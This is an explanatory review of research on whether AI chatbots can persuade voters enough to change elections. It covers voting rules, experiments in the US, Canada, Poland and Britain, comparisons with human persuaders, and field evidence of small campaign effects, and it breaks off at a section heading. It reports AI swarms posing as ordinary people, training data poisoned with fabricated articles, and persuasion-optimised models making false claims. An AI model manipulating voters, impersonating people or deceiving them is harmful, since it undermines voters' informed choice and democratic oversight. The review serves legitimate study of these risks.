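# AI persuasion and elections: whether it could change how voters rank candidates, and what threshold models show

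## What it takes to change an election through persuasion

In elections, AI persuasion means that a computer system changes which candidate a voter prefers or whether the voter turns out. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, which can argue for a position in conversation and write messages on request. Political scientists have spent decades measuring how well campaigns change voters' minds. The question is open again because one language model can hold separate conversations with a great many voters.

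Whether AI persuasion could change an election result depends on how convincing the system is and how many people engage with it. It also depends on whether those it persuades still hold their new opinion on election day, how close the race is, and the voting rule.

### Rankings and voting rules

A preference ranking is a voter's list of the candidates, ordered from most to least preferred. With three candidates, A, B and C, there are six possible rankings: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. A ranking shows the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength. A voter who adores A and barely prefers B to C has the same ranking, ABC, as one who slightly prefers A to B and detests C.

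An influence campaign tries to raise or lower one candidate, the target candidate, in voters' rankings. The effect of moving the target by one place depends on the voting rule. Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, so only first places count. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second earns one and a third earns none. Plurality with runoff, used in French presidential elections, holds a second vote between the top two candidates if nobody has more than half of the first places.

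The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters that pulls these rules apart:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality rule, with 8 votes to 7 for B and 6 for C. In a runoff, C drops out, C's six supporters vote for B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. C wins under the Borda count, with 26 points to 21 for B and 16 for A.

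Suppose a campaign for A persuades three of the six CBA voters to move A from third place to second. The plurality count stays at 8, 7 and 6, but those three voters now prefer A to B, so A wins the runoff by 11 to 10. Suppose instead, starting again from the table, that a campaign for B persuades three of the seven ACB voters to move B from third to second. The plurality count again stays the same, and so does the runoff count, because these voters' favourite, A, is still in it. But under the Borda count, B gains three points, C loses three, and B wins by 24 to 23.

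All this assumes that people vote for the candidate they like best. A voter who likes C best but thinks C has no chance may instead vote for whichever of A and B they prefer. In that case, the order of their second and third choices determines their vote in a plurality election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as strategic voting, as opposed to sincere voting.

Experiments also have to account for the voting rule. Poland elects its president in two rounds, so in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked Polish participants whom they would choose in the first round and in a runoff between the two leading candidates.

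### Votes and margins

The margin is the difference in votes or points between a candidate and the strongest rival. Suppose A leads B by 510 votes to 490, a margin of 20. If ten of A's voters switch to B, the race is tied, and an eleventh switch makes B the winner. Without converting any of A's voters, B would need 21 new voters to win. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates*, the political scientists Kalla and Broockman explain that a new voter nets a campaign at most one vote, while a convert can net two because the opponent also loses a vote.

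A voter who switches changes the margin by two votes only if the switch is between the two leading candidates. Winning over a minor candidate's supporter, or persuading a rival's supporter to stay home, changes it by one. People reading results often confuse changes in vote share with changes in the margin. If 1% of all voters switch from one leader to the other, the gaining candidate's share rises by 1 percentage point (pp), but the margin changes by 2 pp.

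Persuasion, in the strict sense, changes whom a person prefers, while mobilisation changes whether they vote or act. *Not by turnout alone*, an analysis of the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections, starts from the fact that results change between elections only because different people vote or the same people vote differently. A campaign can try both persuasion and mobilisation, but seldom with the same person. If someone already supports its candidate, the campaign can only try to get them to vote. Lin and colleagues gave their chatbots different instructions for supporters and opponents of the candidate being promoted.

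Whether switched votes change an election also depends on where those voters live. Canadians elect a local member of parliament, and the leader of the party with the most seats becomes prime minister. A few thousand switched votes could decide several close districts there, or change no seats if they were all in safe districts. We can't tell which would happen from a national average.

### What an experiment measures

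People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't in how interested they are in politics and how settled their views are. Comparing the two groups afterwards would therefore reveal little about the chatbot's effect. In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by chance who has the conversation. Kalla and Broockman compare this to a drug trial, in which some patients receive the drug and others a sugar pill. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the difference between their average outcomes is too large to be luck, the treatment caused it. This difference is called the treatment effect.

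If 43% of the people who talked to a chatbot intend to vote for the candidate it argued for, against 40% of the others, the estimated treatment effect is 3 pp. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −1 pp to +7 pp. That range includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Researchers therefore recruit thousands of people, and often ask the same question before the conversation so they can adjust for what each person already thought.

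Persuasion studies use different comparison groups, which affects the size of the effects they report. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed part of their sample a placebo video on an unrelated subject. In their US experiment, Lin and colleagues instead divided people between a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris and one that argued for Donald Trump. If two rival chatbots each move people two points towards their own candidate, the groups end up four points apart, which is twice the effect of one conversation.

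Lin and colleagues asked participants to rate their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), and their likelihood of voting on a second scale from 0 to 100. They also asked whom participants would choose if the election were held that day, with options for a third-party candidate and for not voting. Changes in preference are measured in points on the scale, while changes in the answers to the vote question are measured in percentage points of vote choice. The two figures look alike, but there is no fixed way to convert one into the other.

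An average shift of 3 points towards Trump among 100 voters can change several votes or none. If every voter moves from 20 to 23, all of them still prefer Harris and no vote changes. If 95 voters don't move and five go from 20 to 80, the average shift is still 3 points, but five votes switch to Trump and the margin changes by 10 pp. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by asking people how they would vote.

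Some experiments ask about policies rather than candidates. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with policies, such as a higher minimum wage, on a five-point scale, and also recoded the answers to separate support from opposition or indifference. A voter may change their mind about a policy and still rank the candidates the same way, so an effect on policy opinions is less direct evidence of an effect on votes than a change in candidate rankings would be.

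### How AI reaches a voter

The most direct route, and the one that experiments have mostly tested, is a chatbot instructed to argue for a candidate. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, participants first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The chatbot built its case around those answers over three rounds of conversation and could respond to objections as soon as participants raised them. Outside an experiment, though, voters have to agree to the conversation and stay in it.

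AI can also produce the material that campaigns already use, such as advertisements, letters, text messages and videos. Campaigns can distribute it through their usual channels, and voters don't have to agree to anything. The main promise of AI here is volume, and with it microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message to fit data about a small group or a single person. Chen and colleagues suspect that studies of single messages understate what language models can do, because a message cannot adapt once the campaign has sent it.

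A different approach is to run social media accounts that pose as ordinary people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a "swarm" as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal in varied language, adjust to people's reactions as they come in, and need little human supervision. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from simple botnets, from invented personas that human operators still direct, and from campaigns run by people who merely use AI tools. A botnet mostly repeats messages to make them more visible, whereas a swarm could make a view look popular among people who seem independent of one another. Schroeder and colleagues argue that citizens adjust their opinions more to what their peers appear to think than to evidence, in which case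 a swarm could persuade people without any single post making a good argument.

Finally, voters may ask a chatbot for advice without any campaign being involved. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described Americans who were using AI assistants to research their ballots, and even to choose a candidate, before the midterm elections. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters a week before the 2025 parliamentary election against relying on chatbots for voting advice. Four chatbots it tested often recommended the same two parties whatever preferences the user had expressed. The authority considered this bias clear but not deliberate. A lean towards the same parties would not cancel out over many voters, as random errors largely would.

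These routes can overlap. Schroeder and colleagues describe operators who publish large numbers of fabricated articles online for web crawlers to collect as training text for language models. The operators hope that a later assistant will repeat the claims to someone who asks in good faith.

### From one conversation to a result

Chen and colleagues build their framework on an older idea from the political scientist John Zaller: a voter must first receive a message and can only then accept it. Laboratory studies usually measure acceptance alone, because the researchers have already paid the participant to read or listen. Splitting the two steps further gives a rough sum for a whole campaign:

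```
lasting switches = people reached
                 × share who engage
                 × average effect on each of them
                 × share of the effect that lasts until the vote
                 × spread to others
```

Suppose a campaign shows a million voters an invitation to chat, and 2% accept, which makes 20,000 conversations. A net 5% of those who talk, or 1,000 people, move from the rival to the target candidate. Half of them still prefer the target candidate on election day, so 500 votes switch and the margin changes by 1,000. If each lasting switch leads, on average, to another half a switch among friends and family, the spread factor is 1.5 and the margin changes by 1,500. Either change is enough to reverse the result in a district decided by 800 votes. In an election with ten million ballots, a change of 1,000 votes is a hundredth of a percentage point.

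Because the factors multiply, a very small one cancels out a large one, and which factor is small depends on how the AI reaches voters. A persuasive chatbot may have a sizeable effect on the few people who talk to it. A generated advertisement reaches far more people, but most of them hardly notice it. Voters choose to engage with a general assistant, but there may be nobody steering its answers towards a particular candidate.

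The calculation also treats the factors as independent, but people who accept an invitation to talk politics may be easier or harder to persuade than the paid participants used to estimate the effect. Chen and colleagues raise this problem with their own calculation. It also leaves out the opponent, who can use the same tools on the same voters, so the net effect on the vote is the difference between the two campaigns' effects.

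### Three positions

Much of the disagreement about AI and elections is about which of these factors dominates.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, argue that the ability to respond to each user could make conversational systems "much more influential than conventional campaign media". If they are right, the effect per person could be large enough that a campaign in a close race would not need to reach everyone. They caution that outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive chatbot and encounter many competing messages.

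Sceptics expect the effects on elections to stay small. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters are hard to influence, especially in general elections, where party labels already guide their choices, and that people often forget early persuasion by the time they vote. Chen and colleagues emphasise how many voters engage, because a campaign has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. They allow that this could change as more people use chatbots.

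The remaining position depends on influence spreading between voters. Corò, Cruciani and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Social Influence to Control Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, study a mathematical model in which people pass influence to their contacts, and a voter moves the target candidate up their list after receiving enough of it. A campaign can therefore reach only a few people directly, known as seeds, and still have a large effect through their contacts. But this requires political opinions to travel between acquaintances roughly as the model assumes. If they don't, the spread factor stays close to one and the network adds almost nothing.

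## The case that AI conversations are strong enough to move votes

People who expect AI to change election results start from the effect of a single conversation. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Chatbot experiments in three national elections have found larger effects, and later experiments have found that leading models are more persuasive than professional persuaders.

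### Three national elections

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates around the time of their elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024, when Harris and Trump were campaigning. For the 2025 elections, they recruited 1,530 Canadians, who talked to chatbots arguing for either Mark Carney or the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, and 2,118 Poles, who talked to chatbots arguing for either Rafał Trzaskowski or his more conservative rival, Karol Nawrocki.

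Nature's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, contains the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies, and describes the study's set-up. The researchers gave the US chatbot each participant's starting preference and stated likelihood of voting. They instructed it to be respectful and fact-based, to begin by acknowledging the participant's views, and to use analogies. The conversation took about eight minutes.

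Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Nature Asia (2025) reported that they also knew it would try to persuade them, but the researchers report telling participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. A voter who knows that a campaign runs the chatbot may be more guarded, so the effects could be smaller in real use.

Americans who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were on average 2.9 points closer to Trump, on the scale from 0 to 100, than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gaps were much larger in Canada (10.0 points) and Poland (9.9). The 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero, running from 2.0 to 3.7 in the US, 7.5 to 12.6 in Canada and 6.7 to 13.2 in Poland.

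Stated votes changed too. The gap in this table is the difference in a candidate's vote share between people who talked to the chatbot supporting that candidate and people who talked to the one supporting the opponent.

| Election | Gap in preference (points) | Gap in stated vote (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |
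| Poland, runoff | – | Trzaskowski 11.4, Nawrocki 13.3 |

### The effect of one chatbot

Each of these gaps combines the effects of two chatbots. Comparing participants' answers before and after the conversation gives a rough estimate of each chatbot's effect. In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Carney, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, each chatbot moved people 5.2 points towards its candidate. One conversation therefore accounts for about half of each gap.

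The conversations also changed how people intended to vote. The share of Americans who intended to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the increases were about 5 points for Carney and 7 points for Poilievre.

These before-and-after changes are weaker evidence than the gaps between the groups, because there was no control group that talked about something else. Some people may answer slightly differently the second time they see a question, whatever happened in between. That can't explain the gaps, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot and both groups answered twice.

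In an election, the margin between the candidates matters most. In the US experiment, Harris's share was 3.1 pp higher and Trump's 2.2 pp lower among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, so the margin differed by about 5.3 pp. Half of that, about 2.6 pp, is a fair estimate of one chatbot's effect. If 100,000 voters had such a conversation and then voted as they had just said they would, the margin would change by about 2,600 votes. With the Canadian figures, it would change by about 9,000 votes.

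Press accounts differ on which US voters moved most. Some report that Trump's voters moved 3.9 points and Harris's 2.3, while others report the reverse. The regression in the paper's supplement favours the first version. It estimates a gap between the two chatbots of about 3.7 points for someone who started one standard deviation to Trump's side of the average, and about 2.1 points for someone equally far to Harris's side. These gaps are not the same measure as the press figures, so they don't completely settle the question. But they are consistent with the authors' remark in the peer review file that the pro-Trump chatbot was, if anything, the less effective of the two.

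The US chatbots were also meant to raise turnout among their own candidate's supporters and lower it among the opponent's. Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump supporters 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump one. But neither chatbot made the other side's supporters measurably less likely to vote. Most participants had already put their likelihood at 100, so there was little room for an increase. Among those below 100, supporters who talked to their own side's chatbot ended up four to five points above those who talked to the opposing one.

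### Changes below first place

The Polish answers come closest to measuring a change in rankings. A voter whose favourite is a minor candidate can move Nawrocki above Trzaskowski, which changes their vote in the runoff but not in the first round.

Lin and colleagues found the pattern that such changes would produce. The gap in support for Nawrocki grew from 6.3 pp in the first round to 13.3 pp in the runoff, while the gap for Trzaskowski grew only from 9.5 to 11.4 pp. The regression estimates imply that about half of the participants chose neither man in the first round, but only about 15% did so in the runoff. Many participants could therefore change their minds about the two leaders without changing their first choice. If Nawrocki's additional runoff votes came from them, a plurality election would have reflected only about half of his gain.

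This is an inference, because nobody asked participants for a full ranking. The confidence intervals for Nawrocki's two figures also overlap, and the authors label the runoff analysis exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it before seeing the data. Still, it is the best experimental sign so far that a chatbot can reorder the candidates below a voter's first choice, which a first-choice question cannot detect.

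### Why the US effects were smaller

The authors suggest three reasons why the US result, rather than those from Canada and Poland, might be the exception. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, so a chatbot had less to tell them. The US had a two-party contest, while Canada and Poland had more parties. And the US chatbots may have sent mixed messages to the other candidate's supporters, because they had to both win them over and discourage them from voting.

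A smaller experiment fits the first explanation. In the week before the 2024 election, the same team recruited 501 people to discuss a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, which few voters had heard months of campaigning about. Among the 193 who had no strong view, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose chatbot argued against it. Compared with a control group, the 99 strong opponents were 14.8 points more favourable after hearing the case for the measure, and the 209 strong supporters were 5.6 points less favourable after hearing the case against.

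If familiarity limits the effect, AI persuasion should be weakest in a presidential race between two famous people and stronger in contests that get less attention, such as primaries, local elections and referendums. One ballot measure and three national elections are too few to establish this, since they differ in many other ways.

The subject of the conversation mattered too. Lin and colleagues assigned half of the Americans to discuss a policy and half to discuss a personal quality such as trustworthiness. The gap between the opposed chatbots was about 3.8 points for policy but only about 2.0 for personal qualities. Facts turn out to be important, and a chatbot can produce more of them about a tax plan than about whether a candidate is honest.

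### Facts and evidence

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument. These chatbots were still fluent. One compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a gardener keeping a garden healthy. But they persuaded far fewer people. The gap between opposed chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no detectable effect overall, and it moved Nawrocki's own supporters about three points towards Trzaskowski.

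The researchers consider this a challenge to theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that partisans disregard facts that count against their side. If those theories were right, removing the facts should have made little difference, especially among opponents. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the results go against the prevailing view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics.

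One reviewer called the no-facts instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also ruled out critical thinking and counterevidence. The authors replied that the instruction had nearly eliminated facts and evidence, as they intended, but acknowledged that it had also greatly reduced attempts to answer objections in advance. The experiment therefore shows that reasoned, evidence-based argument accounts for most of the persuasive effect, but not how much of that effect comes from the facts alone.

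A campaign would not need special skill to get these results. In Poland, some chatbots were told to persuade but given no advice on how, and the researchers could not detect any loss of effect. They also could not detect a difference in effect between the underlying models, which were versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Llama in Canada and of GPT and DeepSeek in Poland. Some of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision.

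### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain that tested the role of information on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from adults who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee.

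OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. This supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion that studies of single messages understate how persuasive AI conversations can be.

When the researchers then varied the model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for its initial training added about 1.6 pp to its effect. Later training, which shapes how the model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 pp in a direct comparison.

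The team also trained models to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of open-weight models. It raised the effect of the smallest, a version of Llama that can run on a laptop, from about 6 pp to 9 pp, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 pp for commercial models, whose replies may vary too little for selection to help much. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

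The instructions given to the model also mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and "moral reframing", which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values. Telling the model to provide as much information as possible worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 pp, 27% more than the 8.3 pp from a bare instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing did worse than the bare instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners ask open questions and listen without judgement. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 pp.

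The number of checkable claims a model made, such as a statistic or a statement about what a law does, explained most of these differences. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to give information, and fewer than ten under the other strategies. With every technique combined, the estimated effect reached 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially opposed the position, according to Vargiu and Nai.

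Those last two figures are the largest in the literature, but they concern policy statements, many of which participants had probably never considered in detail. The US experiment on candidates found effects of around 2 percentage points and is the better guide to a presidential election.

### AI against expert persuaders

A large effect in a survey might only mean that attentive, paid participants are easy to persuade. One test is to have skilled humans try to persuade them too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran this test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the experiments on opinions, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something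 unrelated to politics.

The researchers made the human side stronger in stages. They began with ordinary online workers, then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the best tenth. Next they hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers brought in canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

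| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

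Even the highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders, which count coached debaters twice, was 4 percentage points below the AI's average. Among participants who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI also had a larger effect than the humans on donations of real money.

The six models tested were two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two OpenAI models, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive, but the overall result did not depend on any one company's models.

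### The same AI at human speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead over the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about as long as a debater before each reply and kept its messages to a similar length. Its estimated lead fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

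The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

That is a strong pattern, but the experiment changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the number. Judging by the increase the researchers report, coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. Humans seem to get more out of each claim, and the AI wins by making many more of them.

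For campaigns, this means an AI can beat an expert only if the reader will take in several hundred words at a time. Many political text messages are much shorter than that, and in those an AI might do no better than a good debater, except that it could reach more people.

Some features of the experiment held the humans back. For instance, they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer, as a real campaigner could. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or a trusted local politician may have an advantage over a debater the voter doesn't know, but these experiments do not test that.

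### Why older comparisons found no difference

Earlier research did not find AI more persuasive than people. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang found that AI was on average about as persuasive as human communicators, and an earlier debating system could not match the professional debaters it faced.

Both the AI systems and the tests have changed since those studies, so the newer results do not show that the studies were wrong. Current models can produce detailed, relevant arguments on almost any policy within seconds. The recent experiments also let the models converse and instructed them to provide information, the most effective strategy known. In the British data, conversation was 40–50% more persuasive than a single message. A study that compares one short AI text with one short human text removes most of these advantages, much like the slowed-down condition, in which the AI and the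 experts tied. An average over many such studies is therefore not a reliable estimate of how persuasive a current model can be in a long conversation.

### Accuracy

An AI that persuades by making many claims will make some false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments and found that methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is probably because a model that keeps making claims eventually runs out of good evidence. Rand, who worked on both the British and the three-country experiments, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

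Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates were rated less accurate in all three countries. Lin and colleagues used another AI system with web search to score the chatbots' statements for accuracy from 0 to 100. In the US experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The gap was smaller elsewhere, at about 5 points in Canada and about 6 in Poland. The US difference reappeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening messages for the same task.

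The team tested the AI fact-checker for political bias. Its ratings of 207 news articles agreed with those of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the professionals agreed with one another. A panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans also reviewed its verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements, and the panel's average judgement supported the verdict on all 80. But some of the verdicts are more matters of judgement than of fact. One pro-Trump passage credited his tax reforms with economic growth and scored 25 because it didn't mention that the growth had begun under Obama.

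In the experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to participants' sense that their partner had made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

Chatbots don't need false claims to persuade, though. The pro-Harris chatbot was more accurate than the pro-Trump one and at least as persuasive. US conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. In the Massachusetts experiment, which produced the largest effects in the work by Lin and colleagues, the chatbots' median accuracy score was 90 out of 100. A campaign could probably limit its chatbot to true statements and still persuade nearly as well, so rules against political falsehoods would not do much to limit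 this kind of persuasion.

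## The case that effects on elections will stay small

Sceptics start from the evidence that real election campaigns had usually changed very few votes by election day. Those campaigns employed professionals, chose which voters to approach and had every reason to try to win them over.

### Campaign contact before general elections

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts voters chosen at random. These campaigns used mail, phone calls, doorstep visits, leaflets, and television and online advertisements.

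| Contest and timing | Average effect (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 percentage points means that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. Kalla and Broockman think the literature could support at most one in 175. They conclude that campaigns can persuade people in both primaries and ballot measures, but the evidence is weaker for primaries because the interval includes zero.

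The narrow interval in the first row mostly reflects the effect of mail. Averages of this kind give more weight to more precise studies, and one large mail experiment carries roughly 70% of the weight, judging by the confidence intervals. There was so little evidence on conversations that Kalla and Broockman set up their own studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Its canvassers asked voters which issue was most urgent to them and whom they would vote for, then argued for the endorsed candidate on that issue. A comparison group had a doorstep conversation about something else.

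Four of these experiments measured the effect during the last two months of the 2016 campaign. It averaged about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction to the one intended (95% confidence interval roughly −2.2 to +1.7). Across all the studies of personal contact close to a general election, old and new, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points (interval −0.50 to 1.66).

Working America's canvassers could persuade people in other settings. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, their visits in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, but that gain had disappeared by election day. When they made the same case closer to the election, it had no detectable immediate effect. Lin and colleagues ran their US chatbot experiment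 at the same stage of the 2024 campaign as the early Ohio visits, so a sceptic would expect much of its effect to fade too.

The canvassing and chatbot results conflict less than they seem to. One conversation with a US chatbot changed a candidate's share of stated votes by one to two points, and the interval for the effect of personal contact extends to 1.66 points. The field experiments therefore can't rule out an AI canvasser as persuasive as that chatbot, but they make effects of five points or more look implausible in an American general election.

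### Advertisements

A small average effect could hide large effects on some people, or large effects in opposite directions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested whether effects varied in this way during the 2016 presidential race. In 59 experiments over 29 weeks, they randomly assigned 34,000 Americans to watch either campaign advertisements (49 in all) or one for car insurance, and then asked them about the candidates.

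On average, an advertisement changed people's rating of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. A few weeks produced striking results, but with only 1,000 or 2,000 people in each week's survey, some would do so by chance. Coppock and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured such striking results, and that theories about which messages suit which audiences partly rest on them.

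Campaigns' private tests avoid that problem if researchers can see all of them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the complete archive of video tests for Democratic candidates on Swayable, a commercial platform, from 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 advertisements and about 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other 2020 races and 2.3 points in the 2018 races. In most experiments, people rated how likely they were to support a candidate, but converting the ratings into votes gave similar results. Participants had just watched the video, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects when campaigns broadcast it.

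They also found that an advertisement one standard deviation above the average was about 50% more persuasive, but features such as negativity, anger or new facts did not reliably predict which advertisements would persuade more. A campaign could use AI to generate hundreds of versions and test them to find the best. If AI-made advertisements vary as much as the human-made ones did, finding an advertisement two standard deviations above the average would raise the effect measured by survey in a presidential race from about 0.8 to 1.5 points, which is a large gain for an advertiser but still a small effect.

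Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that most field experiments measure one contact, and that many effects too small to detect could add up over a campaign. Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied exposure over a longer period by removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a set of research notes, reports that this had no detectable effect on people's knowledge, polarisation, perceptions or behaviour. Those people could still see political advertising elsewhere, so the experiment only tested the effect of advertising on those two platforms.

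### Messages about voting

Campaigns have had more success with turnout than with persuasion, though only slightly more when they use digital messages. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes the largest published experiment on text messages. Katherine Haenschen and colleagues worked with Vote.org, a nonprofit that encourages voting, to randomly assign about 7.1 million people to receive texts or not before the 2018 midterms. They checked official voting records and found that the texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 voters per 1,000 people. Messages that only urged people to vote early led the same number of people to vote sooner.

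The effect of Haenschen's texts is close to that of a Facebook experiment during the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports a direct effect on turnout of 0.24 percentage points for users assigned to both a banner and messages in their feed. Working America's canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points in 2016. Even if an AI could write texts that worked twice as well as Haenschen's, a campaign would gain only another 2.5 voters per 1,000.

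Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested digital advertising in an experiment with two million people. The advertising had no effect on turnout on average, though it affected some groups differently. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) argue from such results that researchers pay too much attention to averages. If a campaign brings out its own supporters and discourages its opponent's, total turnout can stay the same while the margin changes.

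### What a better persuader could overcome

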